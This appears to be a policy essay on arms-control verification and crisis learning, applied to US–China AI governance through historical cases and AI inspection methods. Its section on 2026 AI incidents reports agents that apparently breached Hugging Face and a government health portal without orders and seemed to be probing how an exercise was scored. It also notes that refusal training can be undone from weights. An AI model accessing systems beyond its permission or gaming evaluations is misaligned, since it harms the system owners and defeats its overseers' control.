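B can make cheating easier to detect by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or handing over data. If A learned only whether B was complying, some arrangement of this kind would always work, even without detecting every violation. In the example the whole dispute is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, so the prize for cheating can't be larger than that, and even a prize that large would require only about a 94% chance of detection.

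Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that two states could agree to limit even a weapon that promised a decisive advantage, provided that inspections revealed nothing else. If one state broke the deal, the other would know at once and would be no worse off than without a deal.

Real inspectors do learn other things, and this adds a second condition. Let Wo be what A can expect from attacking or racing with the help of what its inspectors have learned, and let Vc be what B can expect without a deal. The deal also requires:

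1 + δWo − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal, A by exploiting its inspectors' knowledge and B by expelling them and arming. (The 1 is the value of the current period, which they have already divided.) The right side is everything there is to divide. If the left side is larger, no division will keep both states in the deal.

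Suppose that without a deal A expects 14 and B expects 4, so their conflict wastes 2, and that the new weapons would be worth 19 to B. With the other numbers unchanged, the condition fails once Wo exceeds about 14.6, so inspections that improved A's prospects in a conflict by slightly more than 4% would make a deal impossible.

Secrecy is therefore poor evidence of cheating. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that B would refuse inspectors even if everyone already knew it was arming, because it would do worse in a conflict after letting them in.

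### Iraq, battleships and satellites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Saddam Hussein gave up his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam kept obstructing the inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that he still had something to hide.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors chiefly to protect himself. The United States was supporting Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used inspectors' visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits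 Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and captured recordings include discussions of whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American intelligence could not have uncovered Iraq's weapons programmes without inspectors. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

Coe and Vaynman also claim, less convincingly, that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have satisfied Washington and prevented the 2003 invasion. They cite the work of the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that such inspections were practical, but the group searched the country after Saddam had fallen. Saddam had let UN inspectors return in late 2002, even to his palaces, and they found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States invaded anyway, and may have wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found.

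Naval limits between the world wars worked without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and looked nothing like a merchant ship. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon learn of any new battleship. Spies could miss smaller breaches, and several Japanese cruisers were heavier than the treaties allowed. But a large fleet of illegal battleships would have been almost impossible to hide.

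The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly expand its army from trained reserves. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Germany had lost a war and had little choice. Britain refused to admit inspectors because its military stocks had fallen dangerously low and it didn't want anyone to find out. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". He and his colleagues feared that if France saw how little Britain had, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

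Ease of checking helped the naval treaties succeed, but the need to save money probably did too. Battleships were among the most expensive weapons of the time, and governments were short of money after the war.

During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons each side could count without the other's help. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By 1972 the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, so SALT I needed no inspectors. Each government also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check on it. The INF Treaty was an exception because it included inspections, which were designed to protect other secrets.

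In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe give more of the credit to changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so photographs couldn't always distinguish them. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos, while its space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. Better satellites and more recognisable missiles probably both helped.

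These cases show that governments have often worried about the trade-off, but not how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. However, those races involved only a few negotiations. Nobody can measure S or Wo for a real government, so historians have to rely largely on what officials said, and officials who dislike a limit have good reason to complain that it can't be checked.

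The model also assumes that both states agree on what a war or an arms race would bring. If each expects to win, they may refuse a deal that would be easy to verify. Commercial satellites have photographed hundreds of new missile silos in China since 2021, for example, but China has declined to negotiate limits on them.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

An observer using satellite images can count factories more easily than work out what they are for. Vaynman and Volpe therefore ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, they will also learn more about things they did not come to check.

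They classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, and compared attempts to control them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits are possible if states rely on spying or restrict inspections: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Limits are possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | The "dead zone", where agreement usually fails: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 |

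States can accept intrusive nuclear inspections because they reveal little about anything else. Inspectors need to go inside a plant because it can enrich uranium for either a power station or a bomb, but the plant has little to do with the rest of a country's economy or armed forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that Moscow would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognised that inspections could give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

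A ban on anti-satellite weapons is hard to verify because military and civilian spacecraft look alike and both are widely used. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The superpowers tried several times in the 1970s and 1980s to ban these weapons. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused but couldn't easily prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites. It was also preparing to test an anti-satellite missile, so verification may have been a convenient objection.

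Biotechnology is the only technology in the dead zone that states have agreed to limit. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the convention as a warning for AI, because a military AI agreement that nobody can verify may add little to anyone's security.

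### What an AI inspector would need to see

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in code that outsiders can't read, and armed forces and businesses will probably use AI for many purposes. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

That seems too pessimistic for some limits, because advanced AI also requires large numbers of specialised chips. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on making nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs. Inspectors can check the first by visiting a few large plants that work slowly, whereas bombs could be assembled at many military bases. Large data centres are more like the plants, because their size and power use make them hard to hide.

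A data centre is much more entangled with the rest of the economy than a nuclear plant. It may serve banks, hospitals and armed forces at the same time, all of which have secrets.

Governments could avoid distinguishing military from civilian AI by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles and relied on spies to report any that appeared. The cost to their economies would have been enormous. A ban on all very large training runs, in which developers use many chips to create a new model, would be easier to check than a ban on military runs alone, but both countries would lose the civilian benefits of the banned models.

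The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes three tasks for inspectors: tracking chips, checking that they aren't being used for large-scale training, and certifying tests of finished models. Each task would expose different secrets.

| What inspectors examine | What they could confirm | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a country has | How it got them, including any smuggling routes |
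| Data centres | Where the chips are and whether they are running | Where to aim sabotage, and how well the site is protected |
| Training runs | Whether anyone is training a model above an agreed size | Data, code and research methods |
| Finished models | What a model can do | Its weaknesses, its military uses and perhaps its weights |

China may be especially reluctant to declare its chips, because a full list could help Washington tighten its export controls. The United States may worry more about inspections of training runs, since its companies have valuable methods that Chinese companies could copy. Both would have to consider whether disclosure would make sabotage easier. Supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay vulnerable to sabotage, but few governments would willingly reveal the layout of theirs.

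Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can ask its owner to account for how the chips were used. A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days. If the declared work adds up to only 8.1 million chip-days, the missing 900,000 would be enough to run 10,000 chips on a secret project for all 90 days.

A careful cheat would fill the gap with false records. Inspectors could catch this by repeating a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. If the owner had falsified 300 records and inspectors checked each record with a 1% probability, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of checking at least one false record. Sampling eases the trade-off because inspectors see only a small part of the site's work, though even a small sample may contain an important secret.

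*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines the technical difficulties. An AI system can give slightly different results when it runs the same task twice, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied. Duplicated operations also complicate the accounts. Chips may have hidden features that could defeat the checks, and inspectors would need a way to search very large numbers of chips for them. The paper also considers people as a source of evidence, and how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

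### How much is ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could check some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need large investments in new equipment. It estimates that states could learn to verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The estimate is more encouraging because it deliberately uses pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but neither government has announced such an effort.

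Rules about what AI developers do with their chips are the hardest to check. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, inspectors might need access to the details of the calculations, including data and code. These are the secrets that companies and governments most want to protect.

One possible solution is a device that examines the calculations inside the data centre and reports to inspectors only whether those calculations comply. The INF negotiators used a simpler version, a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. But a device for checking AI would have to handle much more complicated evidence, and each government would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with it. One side could also subvert a neutral inspectorate, as the CIA did when it used UN inspection teams to spy in Iraq.

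Tests of finished models raise another difficulty because, as Patell and Guest note, someone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Inspectors would therefore have to establish that a model was safe when tested and had not been altered since. They would also need to rule out undeclared powerful models, perhaps by tracking most of the other side's chips.

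Each country's own inspectors could do some of this work, but their reports might not convince a rival. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says Chinese regulators can already examine training data and algorithms for public AI services. China's rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Dario Amodei has proposed such a role for American laboratories, but American law doesn't require one. Even if both countries adopted it, each would have to decide whether to believe evaluators working under the other's government.

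Official talks have started with subjects that require less openness, such as testing methods, which a government can explain without handing over its models. The planned channel for reporting serious incidents was not yet working in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Institute for Progress wants Washington to also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access, verification and relative advantage could complicate even the current talks.

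Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could instead limit how they use AI, because they can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology behind it. But they would discover a violation only after the damage was done. Some behaviour is also invisible. If an army promises to keep people in charge of major decisions, its rival can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch.

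### Promises that cost something

A government unwilling to admit inspectors could try to prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice that an aggressive government would refuse to make. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might do this if it were close to a decisive advantage, and find that the most familiar methods work badly.

One of these methods is spending money up front. Suppose that avoiding a Chinese attack while the United States develops AI is worth 3 to an American government that wants only peace, but 13 to one that plans to dominate China afterwards. The aggressive government would pay any amount the peaceful one would, so the payment doesn't help China tell which one it faces. Committing to pay later has the same defect if the government must pay regardless of what it does.

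A penalty that depends on how the government behaves is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. China could check that the chips were there without looking inside an American laboratory.

This would work only if losing its chips would harm a state more than dominance would benefit it. A state with a decisive advantage might also be able to take its chips back by force, if it could do so before the host destroyed them. China would also want to know how many chips the United States had kept at home, and it couldn't be confident of the number without some form of inspection.

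Other measures would leave a public record. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations. China could read such rules without inspecting data centres, but it couldn't be sure that the models would follow them or that a later government would keep them. Patell and Guest think that several such measures together might reassure China even if each is weak alone.

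The strongest guarantee would be AI that could not help its owner dominate another country. Special features in chips might enforce such limits, but the technology may take several years to develop. Rivals would also have to verify that the limits worked, which raises most of the same problems as inspection.

Costly signals seem more useful for supporting promises about how a country will use AI than for replacing checks on what it builds. If two governments agree to stop large training runs, neither will learn much about the other's compliance from chips stored abroad or a new law on the use of force.

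### A trial inspection

Governments could run experiments to measure the trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets. The United States and an ally could choose a large data centre and ask one team to hide a forbidden training run there. Inspectors would try to find it and to learn everything they could about the site's customers, security and research. Repeated trials would give rough estimates of how often inspectors catch cheating and how much else they learn. American and Chinese inspectors could later run the same exercise at a site with no real secrets.

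Such trials would not show whether either country could hide an entire data centre. That depends partly on whether dangerous models continue to need enormous numbers of chips. If researchers halved the required computing power every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. A country could hide 3,000 chips much more easily, especially if it had made them itself, because no foreign company would have a record of the sale.

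Good results would also make it easier to tell whether a government is refusing inspections to protect its secrets or to keep its lead. After the September summit, Donald Trump said the United States was ahead by at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Better inspection methods might change his mind if he meant that China would learn too much, but probably not if he meant that the leading country should not accept limits.

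## Does it take a crisis to reveal a shared danger?

A president who won't open up while his country is ahead might change his mind after a bad enough scare. Many people expect arms control to work this way, with officials accepting in principle that a weapon threatens both sides but doing little about it until they have nearly used it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, governments will learn about the danger of AI after the damage is done, and Nye's theory that they can also learn through talks and expert argument is not much help.

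A near miss can certainly be informative. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that the two sides' safeguards are sound, so that they come close to accidental war in only 1% of years. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the safeguards are weak, so that they come close in 20% of years. If they come close this year, the chance that the safeguards are weak rises to:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 83%

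A brief crisis could change a government's mind about a shared danger more than years of seminars, if its leaders blame the safeguards for the crisis. A leader who thinks the other side backed down because he stood firm may instead conclude that the next crisis will go well too.

### Cuba and the hotline

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that Nikita Khrushchev remove the missiles. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over the island, killing the pilot. The same day, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove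 the American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. He didn't know that the Soviet forces in Cuba also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. American officials learned this only decades later, so the crisis had changed their minds even though they underestimated the danger.

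Kennedy and Khrushchev had struggled to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis. One long letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his final acceptance to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link, and it was working ten weeks later. American negotiators had suggested better communications before the crisis, but nobody had treated the matter as urgent. The hotline cost almost nothing, and neither side had to give up any weapons for it.

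### Three inspections or seven

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was a more serious limit. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, partly because radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. They got stuck on underground tests. Seismometers could detect a tremor but couldn't always tell an explosion from an earthquake. Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Khrushchev thought they would spy.

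In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, had understood from the American negotiator Arthur Dean that this would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. Washington came down to seven, but Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three, and he felt that the Americans had made a fool of him.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose seismometers record 70 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union, ten of which are secret tests. If inspectors pick tremors at random, three visits have about a 37% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven have about a 68% chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances are about 4% and 10%. Real inspectors would choose more cleverly, but seven visits would still have been a much better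 deterrent against a programme of secret tests, and neither number would have been much use against a single test.

The negotiators never resolved their dispute over inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed leaving underground tests out of the test ban treaty. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside the other's territory, so the treaty didn't need inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished the text in Moscow in ten days.

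Washington and London had offered much the same test ban treaty in August 1962, and Moscow had turned it down. The missile crisis came between the refusal and the acceptance, which is fairly good evidence that it mattered. But other things had changed too. Both superpowers had just finished large series of atmospheric tests. Khrushchev's quarrel with China had become public, so he had less reason to worry about offending Beijing. Washington and Moscow also hoped that a test ban would make it harder for China and West Germany to get the bomb. The crisis probably helped, but it is hard to say it was decisive.

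The American Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded four safeguards in return for supporting the treaty: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, and better ways to detect foreign tests. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

After the treaty, each superpower carried out about twice as many tests as it had before, nearly all of them underground. The American stockpile grew from about 25,500 warheads in 1962 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet one from about 3,300 to about 40,000 in 1986. After the crisis, Kuznetsov reportedly warned an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Moscow had probably already planned much of its build-up, but some Soviet officials seem to have concluded from the Cuban crisis that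 they needed more missiles.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, and it stopped both sides from testing very large bombs or studying how nuclear explosions at high altitude would affect missiles and radars. But even after the Cuban missile crisis, they accepted only a limit that left them free to keep improving their weapons.

### The war scare of 1983

The next scare, in 1983, had a less obvious effect. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert.

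Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was. A 1990 review by American intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on East European archives. He finds little evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack during the exercise.

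Scholars also disagree about Ronald Reagan. In January 1984 he gave an unusually conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) argues that the events of the previous autumn had frightened him into changing course before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Reagan's own words partly support her. He wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had depressed him. A week after Able Archer he described Soviet leaders as "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them.

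But Reagan had written a personal letter to Leonid Brezhnev in 1981 and met the Soviet ambassador in February 1983, and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had been pressing for talks for months. Jack Matlock, who helped draft the January speech, saw it as a fuller statement of a policy Reagan already had. Much of the best intelligence about Soviet fears during Able Archer also reached Washington after the speech. It seems likely that the events of autumn 1983 made Reagan more eager to talk, but that he would have tried anyway.

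Even if the scare taught Reagan something, it was not enough for one side to learn it, because he had nobody in Moscow to make a deal with. The INF Treaty came four years later, after a change of Soviet leader.

### Crises without restraint, and restraint without crises

Other crises brought no limits. In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in Berlin. Two days after they withdrew, the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded. In October 1973 Richard Nixon's officials put American forces on alert around the world during a war in the Middle East, and relations with Moscow got worse. In 1979 a computer at an American warning centre showed a mass attack because it was running a training program by mistake. Engineers fixed the fault, but the Senate still put aside the SALT II treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. India and Pakistan fought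 in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, months after their leaders had promised in Lahore to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and both kept enlarging their arsenals.

Great powers have also restrained themselves without a crisis. In 1959 twelve countries, including both superpowers, agreed to keep Antarctica free of military bases and nuclear tests. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without any recent scare involving them. He signed the ABM Treaty and the missile freeze in 1972, when neither superpower thought war was close.

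The leaders of 1972 surely still remembered the Cuban missile crisis, as defenders of the claim could reply, but if we credit a crisis with any treaty signed in the next ten years, no evidence could count against the claim. Rivals clearly don't need a scare to find a common interest. A scare may still help, mostly with measures that make accidents less likely, require little of either side, and have already been drafted. The test ban came within a year of the crisis because diplomats had been arguing over drafts for five years.

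This history is also limited to crises that stopped short of nuclear war, so historians cannot tell from it how often a crisis frightening enough to reveal a shared danger would kill millions of people.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI has not yet caused a crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, but some smaller incidents in 2026 caused alarm. The best known was the attack on Hugging Face by agents built with OpenAI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

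In both cases an AI system got into computers it was not supposed to access, apparently without anyone ordering it to. If an American AI agent did this to a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government. The danger is shared because either country could start a crisis by accident.

The two governments began talking before the incidents. Their first official talks on AI and their statement on nuclear weapons date from 2024, and China announced a new dialogue in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. But the incidents may help explain why the governments agreed in September to create a channel for reporting AI accidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Scott Bessent concentrated on the channel in talks the weekend before the summit. Paul Triolo, a consultant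 on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country.

Yet people can conclude from AI accidents and attacks that their country should compete harder. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times. A Chinese official could just as easily conclude from the Hugging Face incident that American companies are careless and that China should rely on its own systems. Their shared fear of AI would not give either of them a new reason to slow down.

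The scares were also mild from a president's point of view. The two governments were not confronting each other, and no leader had to decide within hours whether to fight. The scares look less like the Cuban missile crisis than like the minor collisions between American and Soviet warships that preceded the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Such incidents might lead to useful rules about accidents without changing anyone's view of the race.

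### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The next steps after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons were the AI dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026. CBS News reports that the United States and China also agreed that month to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The dialogue has met at least once. China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a first session during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Two articles from 24 September also report a session: Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), which quotes a ministry spokesman, and Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global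 governance* describes the November talks as the inaugural ones, but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the summit from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls them "the next round", and the White House used similar wording.

The two sides then scheduled the second session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. It is unclear whether it took place.

According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen to keep people involved in major military decisions. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and make sure it "remains under human control", according to Xinhua as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese Foreign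 Ministry's statement mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

Trump and Xi publicly want different things from AI diplomacy. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let it happen, Interfax-Ukraine and VOA report. Beijing called for more coordination on safety in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September, a Chinese spokesman had said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. International rules benefit the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead, so these positions may reflect each country's place in the AI race as much as its beliefs about the danger.

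On 20 November, Trump suddenly announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, but said that superintelligence, his term for AI in general, "may be too super", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This doesn't flatly contradict his speech, because a private deal between two powers is not global regulation. It may even suggest that he has become more worried. But he was under pressure at home at the time over a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had shown that they disliked data centres. He therefore had good reasons to sound cautious whether or not he had come to see a danger he shared with Xi.

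### What the steps cost

A government that has really changed its mind about a danger should be willing to give something up to reduce it, but so far the two governments have given up very little.

| Step | What each side gave up | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | The option of letting a computer decide to use them | Very low, since neither seems to have wanted this |
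| Dialogue, September 2026 | Officials' time, and perhaps some information | Very low |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The freedom to keep embarrassing accidents quiet | None until somebody has to use it |
| Understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | The option of starting a major operation with no person involved | Low, unless the two sides define it strictly |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Nothing yet | None |

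The understanding on military decisions could require both countries to give up a military advantage. Liao says the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an enemy. A rule that an officer must approve each strike would take away part of that advantage, and American commanders would presumably dislike it too. But an officer could also approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to machines. Centrum.cz points out that the Trump administration hasn't explained which of these would count as enough human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has said how it would monitor the arrangement. Under the current understanding, both armed forces could probably carry on as before.

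The incident channel is more promising, though it also exists mostly on paper. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Triolo thinks that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Using the channel might also be painful, because an American official would have to tell Beijing that an American company had lost control of its agents, and might reveal something about what those agents could do.

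The channel wasn't working by mid-November, about seven weeks after the summit. That was too soon to call it a failure, since the hotline took ten weeks from signature to first use. But the hotline's designers had an easier job, because they only had to connect two capitals and didn't have to decide in advance what counted as an emergency.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests that Xi's warmth towards Trump in Shenzhen was partly an attempt to stop more American chip controls. If so, Beijing may value the AI talks more for keeping Trump friendly than for making AI safer.

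### How to tell whether interests have changed

Easy promises are poor evidence that a government's interests have changed, because a government that had learned nothing would make them too. Suppose outside observers think there is a 30% chance that a scare has really changed a government's interests. The government would sign a vague statement with 95% probability if its interests had changed, and with 90% probability if they hadn't, because signing is good publicity. If it signs, the observers should raise their estimate only to about 31%. If it instead accepts a limit that requires real sacrifice, which it would do with 60% probability if its interests had changed and 10% if they hadn't, they should raise their estimate to about 72%.

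The most convincing sign that a crisis had revealed a shared danger would be a government making a sacrifice soon after an incident that it had refused to make before. Moscow's acceptance of the limited test ban meets this standard fairly well, but nothing in the AI record does yet. Trump could meet it by requiring American companies to report serious incidents and then telling Beijing about one before the press found out. Xi could meet it by stopping a Chinese company from releasing the weights of a powerful model that had failed a safety test. Either of them could meet it by delaying a military system because its operators didn't have time to check its decisions.

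A shared rule on releasing new models would also be good evidence. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both then held back a profitable model because it hadn't met the requirements, their concern would be hard to dismiss as talk.

Observers would still have to rule out other motives. A government might delay an AI model because it didn't work, or accept a limit in exchange for chips or lower tariffs. Knowing what officials were asking for in private, and whether they spent money on the problem after news coverage had faded, would help. Kennedy's government spent money on underground testing after the Cuban missile crisis, which shows how much of the arms competition it meant to continue.

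Governments may also be able to get some of the benefit of a scare without having one. Liao says that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he wants them to do "this homework before paying a terrible price". American and Chinese officials could start by working through a fictional incident together, such as an American AI agent shutting down a hospital in Shanghai during a dispute over Taiwan. They would soon find out whether they knew whom to call and whether they would believe the answer. If they then asked their governments for limits they had previously opposed, that would suggest they had learned from the exercise.

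## Do militaries, officials and companies want restraint?

An official who wanted limits after such an exercise would still have to persuade people with other priorities. A limit that makes the country safer can still leave them worse off. Generals have to prepare for a war that might come anyway, intelligence agencies want to protect their sources, presidents need votes, and companies need customers.

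Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to everyone else in a country, but its air force would lose 3 in cancelled programmes. If the air force has enough allies in the legislature to block the treaty, the president can compensate it with 3 and leave everyone else with a gain of 7. If four services and agencies could each block the treaty and each stood to lose 3, he would need 12 to compensate them, more than the treaty is worth, and would do better to drop it. The safeguards that the Joint Chiefs obtained in 1963 were compensation of this kind.

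Elections can also work against restraint. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. Some of his advisers thought a few hundred land-based missiles would be enough, but Robert McNamara reportedly told Kennedy that 1,000 was the fewest Congress would accept. Rulers who don't face elections also have political worries at home. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Soviet leaders resisted openness partly because they feared it would make their own people doubt the Soviet system.

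### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly and deliberately risked collisions at sea. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) describes Soviet ships deliberately bumping American ones and aircraft making low passes and mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while flying close to the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. Time's *Russia*, an article from the period, reported that American planes, for their part, flew over Soviet warships at least once a day.

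Neither the American nor the Soviet navy gained much from bumping the other's ships, and both risked losing ships and men. According to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, by the historian David Winkler, Soviet officials also seem to have feared that one of their own young officers might start a confrontation between the superpowers. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to their practical approach and the lack of political attention.

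The agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks. Pilots had to be careful when approaching ships, especially carriers launching aircraft. The two navies would send complaints through their attachés in each other's capitals and meet once a year to review them.

The agreement left out what the two sides valued more. At American insistence, it set no rules for submarines operating against other submarines, and both navies went on following and photographing each other's ships. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* argues that each government cared most about reducing incidents in a way that suited its other aims, and that the agreement changed only the form of the contest. That may be right, but the agreement's fit with those aims also helps to explain why the navies kept to the rules.

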